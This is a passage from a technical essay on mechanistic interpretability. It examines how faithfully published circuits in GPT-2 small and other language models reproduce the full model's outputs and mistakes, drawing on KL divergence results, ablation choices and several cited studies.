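Alexandre Variengien, one of the researchers who found the circuit, had already suggested in a reply to a reader how the object could matter. He pointed out that someone can give a bone to a dog, whereas a kiss makes a person's name more likely. The model might therefore have other components that use the object's meaning and interfere with the known circuit. He added that the team had always averaged over the full dataset and had not studied differences between individual examples. They had no good explanation for the variation in the logit difference, which had a standard deviation of about 40%.

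There may also be a simpler explanation, because KL divergence grows with the model's confidence as well as with the circuit's error. If "kiss" makes the full model surer that a name comes next, the divergence will rise even when the circuit behaves just as it does with "bone". We would still have to explain the extra confidence, but its cause need not specifically disrupt the detection of repeated names. Comparing "kiss" and "bone" prompts on which the model is equally confident would help separate the two explanations.

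The basketball doesn't fit the romantic hypothesis. It appears as often as the kiss in the worst mixed pairs, and twice in the worst matched ones. The need for a human recipient doesn't seem to explain this either, since a computer also needs one and never appears.

### The docstring circuit repeats old parameters

The full model predicts the correct parameter for all ten of the docstring pairs on which the circuit matches it least, as we should expect when the divergence is largest for confident predictions.

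| Already described | Correct next parameter | Circuit's top prediction | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `context`, `user` | `tag` | `result` | 8.73 |
| `file`, `server` | `values` | `server` | 7.64 |
| `project`, `tag` | `run` | `project` | 7.54 |
| `text`, `base` | `run` | `table` | 7.43 |
| `option`, `log` | `instance` | `log` | 7.42 |
| `page`, `table` | `files` | `table` | 7.29 |
| `test`, `end` | `model` | `string` | 7.26 |
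| `project`, `image` | `fields` | `value` | 7.12 |
| `url`, `model` | `found` | `url` | 7.12 |
| `table`, `tag` | `result` | `table` | 7.07 |

In six of the ten cases, the circuit repeats a parameter that the docstring has already described. In three of these, it repeats the most recent one. The prediction of `server` instead of `values` would result if the claimed lookup found the right place in the function's first line but copied the name there instead of the one after it, though the prediction alone can't establish that this happened.

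Two of the other wrong answers, `result` and the `table` in the fourth row, are parameters of the function that the docstring hasn't described. The last two, `string` and `value`, aren't parameters. In both of those cases the circuit's next-ranked answers are names of Python data types, such as `int`, so it seems not to be drawing on the names in the function.

The circuit is much less confident here than in the indirect object failures. Its top token is never more than four times as likely as its second. When the right answer is `fields`, the circuit's top three logits are within 0.12 of each other, while the full model gives `fields` about 17 times the probability of its second-ranked token.

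The matched docstring pairs are also less closely matched than uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest. By their description, the patch input changes parameter names only in the docstring, but in all ten pairs that they list, it also changes names in the function's first line. In the worst pair, the clean function is `date(self, options, result, context, user, tag, error)` and the patch function is `date(self, options, result, port, shape, new, error)`. The three replaced names are the two that the docstring describes and the correct answer. The other nine pairs follow the same pattern.

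Changing the first line makes the test harder because it removes the correct answer, `tag`, from the patch input. If `tag` had remained, components outside the circuit might have helped to produce it. The wrong answer, `result`, is one of the names that both inputs share.

Under mixed pairing, seven of the ten worst pairs have the same patch input, a function whose first line is `image(self, key, file, filename, files, line, expected)`. Their clean inputs are all different, but the circuit's top prediction is `file` every time.

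One of the clean functions is `values(self, json, module, count, end, model, index)`, with `count` and `end` already described. The full model correctly predicts `model`. The circuit's top three tokens are `file`, `filename` and `line`, none of which occurs in the clean input. As with "them" in the indirect object task, the circuit's answer comes from the corrupted prompt.

Three of the six parameter names in this patch input are variations on "file". This may matter because a component outside the circuit that promotes recently seen names would then push three times in much the same direction. Only one other pair of the ten has an answer, `image`, taken from its patch input. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for a general reason why the circuit does so much worse on some docstring inputs than on others, but found no clear hypothesis they could confirm statistically.

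### Why the greater-than circuit did better

The worst matched pair for greater-than has the clean input "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15". The full model's top predictions are 30, 25 and 40, and the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid, but the model's are round numbers, while the circuit's are the years just after the start. The divergence is 0.60 nats.

The rest of the list is similar. Its ten entries contain only five different pairs, because prompts repeat, and every starting year ends in 20 or 80. Hanna and colleagues had already found a small mismatch of the same kind, in which the circuit's probabilities rise more sharply around the starting year than the model's do. The circuit seems to capture the rule that the war must end after it began, but not the model's tendency to favor round numbers.

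The circuit follows the rule more strictly than the model does on some of these prompts. When the starting year is 1580, the model ranks 80 among its top three, though the ending year should be later than 1580. The circuit's top three are 90, 83 and 85.

The model and the circuit have the same top prediction even on the ten worst mixed pairs. In eight of them, the clean input is "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", and both rank 95 first. In the other two, the starting year is 1788, and both rank 89 first. The circuit's lower-ranked predictions are sometimes wrong. For example, when the patch year is 1101, its third-ranked prediction for the dispute input is 50.

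Part of the reason is that greater-than is easier to get partly right. Every ending that is valid for the clean input is also valid for the 01 patch year, so a circuit that ignored the clean year completely would still put some probability on the right answers. In indirect object identification, only one name is right, and a circuit that answers the patch input instead of the clean one gives that name very little probability.

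We can estimate how badly such a circuit would do. Suppose the full model spreads its probability evenly over the valid endings. For a clean year ending in $y$, there are $99 - y$ of them. A circuit that answered the patch input would spread its probability evenly over the 98 endings from 02 to 99. The divergence is then

$$\ln\frac{98}{99-y},$$

which averages about 0.98 nats when $y$ is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 98. The real circuit's matched average is 0.08. So the task is forgiving, but the circuit also does much better than one that ignores the year.

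We can use the same formula to test uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's explanation of the worst mixed cases. They point out that these cases combine late clean years with early patch years, so the clean input allows few endings and the patch input allows many. Their heatmap of events and years is broadly consistent with this, since the circuit does especially well on years such as 1705 and especially badly on years such as 1789.

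The size of the effect is wrong, however. For 1694, five endings are valid, so under their assumption of evenly spread probabilities a circuit that had switched entirely to the patch year would diverge by

$$\ln\frac{98}{5} \approx 2.98 \text{ nats.}$$

The listed value is 5.31, but even a starting year ending in 98, which leaves a single valid ending, would give only 4.58. The circuit still ranks 95 first, so it hasn't switched to the patch year.

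Matched patch years also end in 01, so the matched sample includes late years patched with early ones too, yet no matched pair exceeds 0.60 nats. The worst mixed pair combines the dispute of 1694 with "The voyage lasted from the year 1601 to 16". A matched patch input would differ only in having "dispute" instead of "voyage". If both sets of figures are correct, changing this one noun can raise the divergence from at most about 0.6 nats to more than 5, though nothing in the claimed algorithm gives the noun such a role.

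### Mixed divergences that don't fit the listed predictions

Some of the mixed divergences for the other two tasks are even harder to reconcile with the predictions. In one of the worst indirect object pairs, Kevin gives a necklace to Allison. The model and the circuit both rank "Allison" first, yet the listed divergence is 13.50 nats.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The probabilities add up to 1, so the most likely token must have a probability $q$ of at least 1 in 50,000, and

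$$-\ln q \le \ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8.$$

If the full model is almost certain of "Allison", the divergence can't be much more than 10.8 nats. The circuit's listed logits lower this limit further. "Allison" leads the circuit's third choice by 1.62, so even if every remaining token tied for third, $-\ln q$ would be only 9.2.

The other tokens could make up the difference only if the circuit gave some of them far less probability than the model does. If the model gives "Allison" 90%, for example, the circuit would have to make the remaining tokens about $10^{23}$ times less likely, on average, than the model does to reach 13.50 nats. The model's second most likely token is "the", which is also one of the circuit's top three.

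Two more mixed pairs have the same problem. In one, where Justin gives a kiss to Erica, the circuit and the full model both rank "Erica" first, and the listed divergence is 13.35. In the other, from the docstring task, both rank `port` first, and the listed divergence is 12.07. A fourth pair is similar. Its listed divergence is 14.03, and the circuit's third choice is Tiffany, the recipient of a basketball. The limit for a third choice this close to the top is also about 10.8 nats.

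The greater-than list has a similar case. For one of the pairs with a starting year of 1788, the model's logits for 89 and 90 are 28.32 and 27.60, and the circuit's are 28.30 and 27.61, yet the reported divergence is 5.13 nats. For that to be right, the circuit would have to move nearly all its probability to lower-ranked tokens or almost completely rule out some of the model's other likely years.

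The matched lists contain no conflict of this kind. In the example with Stephen and Jacob, "Jacob" leads the circuit's third choice by 6.69, and "Stephen" is even lower, so a divergence of 7.07 is about what we would expect.

The matched docstring figures have the same smaller inconsistency as the indirect object ones. The maximum is 9.97 nats, but the list of the worst pairs starts at 8.73. Elsewhere, the text gives the docstring maximum as 9.97 standard deviations from the mean, but 9.97 is its value in nats. The correct number of standard deviations, 9.19, is in the summary statistics.

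Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso posted the paper in July 2024 and had not posted a corrected version by February 2026. The mixed predictions are still informative, since "them" and `file` are wrong answers whatever the divergence is. But the mixed divergences, including the averages, need recomputing before anyone relies on their size. The matched pairs alone show that two of the circuits can fail badly on ordinary prompts.

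## Does a large gap show a fault in the circuit or in the measurement?

A circuit can diverge from the full model because it lacks something the model uses, or because the ablation feeds it activity so unlike the model's usual activity that even a correct circuit would give a wrong answer. Researchers should change the circuit in the first case and the test in the second. For indirect object identification, the matched failures look like faults in the circuit, while many of the mixed ones may come from the test.

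### The argument over pairing

The case against the indirect object circuit starts from the algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed. None of its steps involve the place or the object, so if the circuit carries out the algorithm by itself, a patch input with a different place and object should not hurt the circuit's performance.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend mixed pairing for three reasons. First, the model doesn't need the information that mixing removes, since we can tell who received the basketball without knowing that it was a basketball. Second, the patch inputs still follow the task's narrow template, so the replacement activity comes from the kind of sentence the circuit is supposed to handle. Third, the prompts on which the circuit fails are ordinary.

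However, Wang and colleagues made a narrower claim than "this circuit reproduces the model's output". They scored the difference between two names' logits and chose replacement activity that preserved the sentence's grammar, so a head outside their circuit could still signal that a name comes next. A circuit that picks the right name may depend on such signals. Mixed pairing can disrupt them, which raises the KL divergence attributed to the circuit.

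The listed predictions give this defence some support. In the ten worst mixed pairs, the giver's name is never among the circuit's top three tokens, but the recipient's name is in three of them. In one of those three pairs, the circuit ranks the recipient, "Tiffany", third, after "them" and "the", and ranks the giver, "Sean", lower. The logit difference is therefore positive, which Wang and colleagues would count as a correct choice, even though the listed divergence is 14.03 nats. In the other seven pairs, neither name reaches the top three, so we can't tell which one the circuit ranks higher.

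The circuit is much harder to defend on the matched failures, where it outputs the giver's name even though the place and the object stay the same. Although this gentler test produces smaller divergences, it gives better evidence against the circuit.

Mixing also can't fully explain the answer "them", because matched patch inputs name three different people too, and "them" would complete those sentences just as well.

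### How the original tests differed

Wang and colleagues found the indirect object identification circuit by patching in activity from a matched prompt with three unrelated names, but they tested it with mean ablation. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso are therefore only half right about this circuit when they write that researchers originally found and tested all three circuits with resample ablation, under stricter pairing.

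Their averages covered prompts with the same template but random places and objects. In the attention heads outside the circuit, the original test therefore also replaced the particular object with a blend of all the objects in the dataset. (The MLPs kept running on the clean input, so the object could still affect the output through them.) Such an average doesn't favor any one object or name much, whereas resample ablation inserts a specific sentence, whose names can compete with the right answer. Mixed pairing therefore differs from the original test mainly by inserting a wrong object, rather than by removing the right one.

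Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that anyone who tests a circuit has to make:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to replace a component's output everywhere, along single edges or along whole paths from input to output
- what to replace it with
- whether to do so at every token position or only at some
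- whether to start from the clean input and destroy its signal, or start from the patch input and restore the clean signal
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

In a comparison of seven published studies, no two had made all the same choices. The table shows how the tests of the three circuits differed.

| Test | Where the researchers intervened | Replacement activity | Input to the main run |
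|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, original | Heads outside the circuit | Average over three-name prompts | Clean |
| Docstring, original | Heads inside the circuit | From the clean input | Patch |
| Greater-than, original | Paths outside the circuit | From the patch input | Clean |
| All three, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso | Edges outside the circuit | From the patch input | Clean |

The original docstring test was lenient because restoring whole heads to their clean values gives the circuit credit for edges it doesn't contain. The indirect object test had a similar weakness because Wang and colleagues specified a circuit of edges but tested whole heads. In a LessWrong post with the same title as their paper, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders report that, under a more precise test, both circuits are much less faithful than their discoverers had found.

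Of the three circuits, only greater-than was first tested in a way that resembled the later test, and it was the only one that did well. With so few circuits, this could be a coincidence, and greater-than is also a more forgiving task. But it would make sense for circuits to do best on the kind of test their discoverers used.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation helps determine what task the circuit has to perform. If the patch input keeps the object, the circuit only has to supply the right name. If the patch input changes the object, the circuit also has to carry whatever the object contributes to the prediction. A comment under the LessWrong post makes the related point that mean ablation is underspecified until one says which prompts the average covers.

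Some gaps are evidence of a fault in the circuit. A claim about a circuit is incomplete unless it specifies which replacements the circuit should withstand, and here we know at least one. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by replacing the names and keeping the rest of the sentence. Under matched pairing, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made the same replacement, so the matched failures count against the circuit.

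### When the model's own effect is close to zero

Wu and colleagues defend circuits in another way, by blaming the normalised faithfulness ratio for most of the terrible scores on single prompts.

One of their tasks is subject–verb agreement. The clean input might be "The book on the table" and the patch input "The books on the table", and the task score is the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural ones. Let $Q$ be the change in this score when the clean input takes the place of the patch input. The normalised faithfulness ratio is the circuit's $Q$ divided by the model's, and *unfaithfulness* is its distance from 1:

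$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right| = \frac{|Q_{\text{circuit}} - Q_{\text{model}}|}{|Q_{\text{model}}|}$$

A perfect circuit has $U = 0$. Suppose on some prompt the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.10. Then $U = 9$, which looks very bad, but the effects differ by only 0.09. If the model's effect were 0.80 and the circuit's 0.71, the difference would still be 0.09, but $U$ would be about 0.11.

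Their most extreme example is a single agreement prompt in GPT-2 small. A circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 on it, but when they allowed more edges the value rose to around 80. The task score lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit and the model can differ by at most 2. For $U$ to reach 80, the model's effect $Q_{\text{model}}$ can't have been more than 2/80, or 0.025.

It is odd that a larger circuit does so much worse. Wu and colleagues explain that a small circuit can match the model on one prompt by luck while computing something quite different on other inputs. As the circuit grows, it may get closer to the model overall but further from it on that prompt. To reduce this noise, they also use a "pessimistic" score, which is the worst unfaithfulness among all evaluated circuits of at least a given size.

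Wu and colleagues tested whether the bad scores arose from averaging, since a circuit chosen for a thousand prompts will fit some of them poorly. They found a separate circuit for each prompt, with a target of 826 edges, but unfaithfulness still ranged from near zero to about 20. They then compared unfaithfulness with the plain difference, $|Q_{\text{circuit}} - Q_{\text{model}}|$. Prompts on which the model's effect was small tended to have worse unfaithfulness but smaller differences, so the extreme scores came largely from dividing by a number close to zero.

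They found that these trends mostly held for agreement, indirect object identification and greater-than in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In greater-than, the plain difference first rises with the model's effect and then falls, so they dropped the prompts in the top 30% of each template's range of effects before computing that correlation. This doesn't weaken their main point, which is about prompts with small effects.

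Division by a small number does not explain why a circuit with the same number of edges captures a smaller *share* of the model's effect when that effect is weak. Wu and colleagues propose a mechanism they call *selective contribution scaling*. They score each edge by its contribution to the output, defined so that the contributions across any complete cut through the network add up to $Q_{\text{model}}$. On prompts with a stronger effect, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute about the same amount.

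Suppose that on a strong prompt the circuit's edges contribute 0.50 and the omitted edges contribute 0.05. The circuit then misses 9% of the effect. If the contributions on a weak prompt are 0.05 and 0.04, the circuit misses 44%, even though the missing amount is smaller.

This can't fully explain the most extreme scores, though. If every edge pushed in the same direction, leaving some out could remove at most the entire effect, so $U$ would never exceed 1. For $U$ to reach 20 or 80, the missing edges must have been counteracting the others, or replacing them must have changed how the remaining edges behave. That may still be harmless if the plain difference is small, but we can't determine this from $U$ alone.

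Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign. For a whole dataset, they recommend summing the effects across prompts before dividing, so that prompts with tiny effects carry little weight. But errors in opposite directions can still cancel. The two prompts in the example above have model effects of 0.01 and 0.80 and circuit effects of 0.10 and 0.71. The average of their unfaithfulness scores is about 4.6, which is far too high. The ratio of the sums is 0.81/0.81, so the recommended score is a perfect 0. The average absolute difference is 0.09, which seems to me the most informative of the three.

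### Can the ratio explain the changed answers?

KL divergence isn't divided by the model's effect, so a weak effect doesn't inflate it. It tends to be largest on prompts where the model is confident, which are not the prompts that make $U$ extremely large.

We can check this on one of the worst matched pairs, in which Rachel gives a kiss to Brandon at the garden. The full model's logits are 18.37 for "Brandon", the right name, and 16.05 for "Rachel", a difference of 2.32. This is below the model's average of 3.56 but within one standard deviation of it. The circuit's logit for "Rachel" is 21.39. "Brandon" isn't in the circuit's top three, so its logit is at most 15.17 and the difference is at most −6.22. The circuit's difference is therefore at least 8.54 below the model's, a gap more than twice the model's average difference.

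The patch input mentions neither Brandon nor Rachel. If we assume that the model has no preference between them there, the unfaithfulness is

$$U \ge \frac{2.32 + 6.22}{2.32} \approx 3.7.$$

So the score is bad, but the denominator is quite ordinary and the plain difference is huge.

A changed top answer can also be trivial if the model's first two choices are so nearly tied that a slight nudge reverses them. But here the model gives "Brandon" about ten times the probability of "Rachel", and the circuit gives "Rachel" about 365 times the probability of its second choice, "the", so the two disagree under any choice of ratio.

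In an appendix, Wu and colleagues say that their experiments with KL divergence gave no qualitatively different results, but they don't give figures. They avoided KL mainly because it becomes infinite when a token's probability is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, as happened with Pythia-160M. However, the matched indirect object divergences are finite and consistent with the listed logits.

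Their conclusion also covers only circuits whose edges they selected automatically by importance, often for the same prompt on which they then tested the circuit. Such a circuit is unlikely to lack an edge that matters a lot on that prompt, but a circuit traced by hand from effects averaged over many prompts could easily lack one.

### An edge can matter on some inputs and not on others

There is good evidence that averages conceal edges of this kind. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of individual edges on individual prompts. For an edge $e$, a clean input $x$ and a patch input $\tilde{x}$, the effect is

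$$S(e, x, \tilde{x}) = Y(x, e(\tilde{x})) - Y(x, e(x)).$$

Here $Y$ is the task score on the clean input, $e(x)$ is the edge's activity on that input, and $e(\tilde{x})$ is its activity on the patch input. They swapped the activity on one edge and recorded how much the score changed.

By their count, this takes two runs of the model per edge and prompt, or about 65,000 runs per prompt for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, so they did it only for indirect object identification in that model. The effect of the same edge varied widely between prompts from the same dataset. The calculation is exact for a given pair of inputs, so this variation isn't estimation error. An edge's importance depends on both the clean input and the patch input.

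Choosing edges by their average effect can leave a circuit with a large worst-case error. Suppose one edge changes the logit difference by 2 on 2% of pairs and does nothing on the rest, so its average effect is 0.04. Another edge changes the logit difference by 0.1 on every pair, so it ranks higher. A method that keeps the edges with the largest averages may keep the second edge and drop the first, and the resulting circuit will be off by about 2 on 2% of pairs. More data wouldn't help, since 0.04 is the correct average.

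A failure of this sort comes from an omission in the circuit, even if the discovery method worked as intended. Méloux and colleagues didn't test whether such an edge causes the failures on kisses or on Rachel, but their result makes it less surprising that a circuit that does well on average fails badly on a few prompts.

The usual shortcuts for estimating these effects add noise, and Méloux and colleagues found that small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits. They also found that KL divergence and the share of changed answers were highly correlated in all their experiments. This gives some reason to take large divergences seriously, although the correlation is between averages over a dataset, not values for individual prompts.

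### Circuits in an altered network

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more directly supports the case for blaming the measurement. When researchers replace the activity outside a circuit, the components inside it receive altered inputs that may never arise in the full model. Geng and colleagues call this *context distortion*, and they asked whether it can make a worse circuit look better than a good one.

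They compared pairs of circuits of the same size. For each circuit, they computed the average KL divergence on 100 prompts and the share of answers that matched the full model's on another 100, with three patch inputs for each prompt. For greater-than, they counted valid completions instead of matching answers. They call a pair *misranked* if the circuit with the lower KL divergence does worse on the answers. Under resample ablation, KL misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs among circuits that four automatic discovery methods found for four tasks in pretrained language models.

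Most of these mistakes were small. On average, the circuit that KL wrongly preferred lost 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, or about three to six answers out of 300. The results were far worse under other ablations. When Geng and colleagues compared edited versions of the greater-than circuit under zero ablation, KL misranked 53.4% of the pairs, slightly worse than chance, and the average loss in the misranked pairs was 25.5 percentage points.

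The same test was run on the published circuits under resample ablation. The indirect object circuit gave the model's answer 99% of the time, which is consistent with a circuit that is usually right and occasionally very wrong. The greater-than circuit gave a valid year 99.67% of the time. The docstring circuit matched the model's answer only 34% of the time, so its failures aren't limited to a few unusual prompts.

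Heimersheim and Janiak's docstring circuit has 24 edges. When Geng and colleagues limited the four automatic methods to 24 edges as well, the circuits those methods found averaged between 28% and 37%, so it would be unfair to blame the docstring circuit's result on a poor choice of edges. Either 24 edges are too few for the task, or the ablation is too harsh for any circuit of that size.

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs that KL had misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged and restored the full model's activity on some connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They succeeded in 96 cases, including 49 of the 50 from resample ablation. In 60 cases, restoring about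 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

This is good evidence that the surrounding activity affects which circuit looks better, but weaker evidence that the measurement is at fault. Fifty attempts is a lot when the two circuits are already close, and it would help to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. The measure of which circuit is truly better also relies on resample ablation, so it could be distorted in the same way.

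Restoring a connection to its normal activity is a lot like adding it to the circuit. If that repairs the answer, it could mean either that the ablation had disturbed the circuit's context or that the circuit was missing a part. Geng and colleagues suggest that the restored connections may carry information about the task or may only stabilize the conditions in which the circuit works, and that future methods should test whether the sources of these connections belong in the circuit.

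The same procedure could help explain the matched failures. Starting from the prompt on which the circuit outputs "Rachel", researchers could restore one group of connections at a time until the output changes to "Brandon", then examine what those connections carry. If they carry the fact that Rachel's name has occurred twice, the circuit is missing part of the algorithm, but if they carry only the general setting of the sentence, the fault is more in the measurement.

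## Do circuits reproduce the model's mistakes?

In all ten of the worst matched pairs for indirect object identification, the full model was right and the circuit was wrong. On other inputs, the model outputs the wrong name and the circuit outputs the right one. This also counts against the circuit, because an explanation of how the model reaches its answers has to cover its wrong answers too.

A search for the largest KL divergence tends to miss such prompts. Suppose the model gives 52% to "John", the wrong name, and 48% to "Mary", while the circuit gives 40% to "John" and 60% to "Mary". Their top predictions differ, but the divergence is only 0.03 nats, far below the matched average of 0.59.

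Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), largely the same group as Geng and colleagues, instead selected prompts by whether the model answered correctly. They ran the full model on a large set of prompts, split them into right and wrong answers, and measured how often each circuit agreed with the model in each group. This method searches for one class of inputs on which circuits might fail, and it takes little compute because only the full model is needed to find them.

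### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Let $y$ be the correct answer to a prompt, $\hat{y}_M$ the model's answer and $\hat{y}_C$ the circuit's. The two measures are

$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = \Pr(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y).$$

Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives, so a different wrong answer doesn't count.

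An "answer" here is the highest-scoring token in a fixed candidate set. For indirect object identification, the set contains only the two names, so a circuit that doesn't repeat the model's mistake necessarily gives the right name. For docstring completion, the set contains the correct parameter and 13 alternatives, so a circuit can also make a different mistake from the model's. The two-name set suits Wang and colleagues' claim about their circuit, but it misses the failures under mixed pairing in which the circuit scored "them" higher than either name.

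By this definition, GPT-2 small rarely makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 test prompts, and the model chose the giver on 884 of them. They tested the circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the prompts the model answered correctly. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would have contained about nine mistakes, too few for a reliable measurement.

They tested the published circuit, with its 26 heads at their original positions and the MLPs left running, and one circuit from each of three automatic methods. The first two methods were ACDC and EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced the third, Edge Pruning, which gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that blends its clean activity with its patch activity. It adjusts these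 numbers by gradient descent, then rounds them so that each edge is either in the circuit or out of it.

All three methods searched for circuits whose output had a low KL divergence from the full model's. This objective didn't depend on the correct answer, so matching the model's wrong predictions counted as much as matching its right ones.

Under mean ablation, the four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The published circuit scored 0.956 on normalised faithfulness but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors, and gave the correct answer on the other 84.8%.

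Zhang and colleagues left out the greater-than task because the model made no mistakes for a circuit to reproduce. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues report that GPT-2 small's top continuation was always a valid year, and that 98.6% of its top five continuations were valid. They also found that the model continues with a later year in sentences where an earlier one would be appropriate, so a test of error agreement for this circuit would have to use sentences like those.

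### Why averages miss the lost errors

Imagine 26,000 prompts, 225 of which the model gets wrong. A circuit with 99.5% correct agreement and 15.2% error agreement matches the model on

$$\frac{25{,}775 \times 0.995 + 225 \times 0.152}{26{,}000} \approx 98.8\%$$

of them. If it reproduced none of the errors, the figure would be 98.6%, and if it reproduced all of them, 99.5%. The whole range from complete failure to complete success on the model's mistakes is less than one percentage point wide.

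Geng and colleagues found 99% agreement between the published circuit and the model, counting a match only when the circuit gave the model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. But they used only 100 test prompts. If their answers were also choices between two names, then at the error rate above there was a 41% chance that the model made no mistakes on those prompts.

Comparing error rates also doesn't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used a test set of 26,000 prompts for a later experiment. Based on their percentages, the published circuit wrongly chose the giver on about 202 prompts and the full model on about 225. Only 32 prompts led both to make this mistake.

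The docstring circuit's original test compared success rates, which don't show whether the circuit and the full model make the same mistakes. In that test, the circuit alone chose the right parameter 42% of the time, and adding three more heads raised this to 58%, slightly above the full model's 56%. At those rates, the expanded circuit and the full model could both be right on as few as 14% of prompts.

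### Close calls

The model's mistakes may be close calls, where any small disturbance could change the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues tried to pair each mistake with a prompt that the model answered correctly and whose margin, the gap between the two highest-scoring candidates, was within 0.1 logits of the mistake's. They found partners for 805 of the 884 indirect object errors and all but two of the 3,536 docstring errors.

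The table shows the percentage of the model's right answers (before the slash) and wrong answers (after it) that each circuit reproduced on these paired prompts. Optimal ablation, in the last column, replaces each component outside the circuit with a constant and trains the constants together to minimize the KL divergence.

| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
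| Indirect object, published | 94.9 / 14.8 | 71.3 / 40.0 | 98.4 / 10.2 |
| Indirect object, ACDC | 91.1 / 11.3 | 80.9 / 24.1 | 96.3 / 8.3 |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG | 81.9 / 42.4 | 73.4 / 51.8 | 92.3 / 45.8 |
| Indirect object, Edge Pruning | 93.0 / 11.1 | 84.3 / 17.3 | 92.7 / 15.4 |
| Docstring, published | 72.9 / 35.8 | 43.4 / 38.9 | 77.3 / 42.4 |
| Docstring, ACDC (larger) | 61.6 / 53.3 | 65.4 / 56.3 | 79.6 / 41.5 |
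| Docstring, ACDC (smaller) | 71.1 / 37.2 | 54.3 / 41.9 | 73.9 / 39.0 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 56.7 / 69.4 | 57.3 / 66.3 | 85.9 / 60.0 |

For indirect object identification, the closeness of the model's choices explains only a little of why the circuit agrees with it less often on wrong answers than on right ones. When right and wrong answers are matched for closeness, the published circuit under mean ablation agrees with the model on 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the wrong ones. Agreement is higher on the right answers in all twelve comparisons for this task.

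Resample ablation narrows the gap, mostly by making the circuit worse, since a circuit that is wrong more often can match more of the model's errors. On the 26,000 prompts, the published circuit reproduced 41% of the model's errors under resample ablation, but it also chose the giver on more than 2,200 prompts that the model got right. The model made the same mistake in only about 4% of the cases where the circuit was wrong.

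Optimal ablation has the opposite effect on the published circuit. Its constants are trained to bring the circuit's output closer to the model's, and they raise correct agreement to 98.4%. But they lower error agreement to 10.2%, so the circuit copies fewer of the model's mistakes.

Mistakes are common in docstring completion, where the model gets 35% of the prompts wrong. The gaps are smaller than on the other tasks, and the EAP-IG circuit has no deficit under mean or resample ablation. Under mean ablation, it reproduces 69.4% of the wrong answers and 56.7% of the equally close right ones. This isn't much of a success, since 56.7% is the lowest agreement on right answers among the four docstring circuits under that ablation. The usual deficit returns once optimal ablation improves agreement on the right answers. Still, every docstring circuit captures something about how the model goes wrong,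 since a random guess among the 14 candidates would repeat the model's exact mistake only 7% of the time.

### Larger models and a score meant to cover mistakes

Whether a circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes depends on the purpose of the explanation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, distinguishes two aims that researchers often conflate. One is to find the components that help the model do the task, and for this it is fine if the circuit outperforms the model. The other is to explain the full algorithm behind the model's behaviour, including unwanted behaviour.

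They give each aim its own score. Both scores start from the normalised faithfulness ratio $f(k)$ of a circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the model's edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk.$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher when the circuit scores higher on the task. CMD, the circuit–model distance, measures how far the circuit's score is from the model's in either direction, so 0 is best. In practice, both are estimated from circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them.

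Zhang and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for six combinations of model and task from this benchmark. Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B answered both the easier and harder sets of school science questions in the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered the harder set, and Llama also did subtraction. These models make far more mistakes than GPT-2 small does when choosing between two names. On the 586 harder test questions, Llama got 122 wrong, Gemma 237 and Qwen 271.

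The CMD scores were good, from 0.164 for Llama on the easier questions down to 0.0036 for subtraction, but many circuits reproduced the model's right answers much better than its wrong ones. Matching errors with right answers that were similarly close calls reduced several of these gaps on the science questions, though the results varied with the model and the size of the circuit. For subtraction, only 20 of the 56 errors had a suitable match, so the evidence is limited.

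CMD is a weak check on whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes, partly because it integrates evenly over the fraction of edges kept. Circuits that keep at least a fifth of the edges therefore account for 80% of the score, and a circuit small enough to interpret hardly affects it.

The task score causes a further problem on the science questions. It is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct on the patch input, averaged over the dataset. The patch inputs for these questions label the options with numbers instead of letters. If the right answer is B on the clean input and 2 on the patch input, the score compares "B" with "2". A circuit could score well by recognising that the answer should be a letter, even if it chooses a different letter from the model.

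### Giving the mistakes more weight

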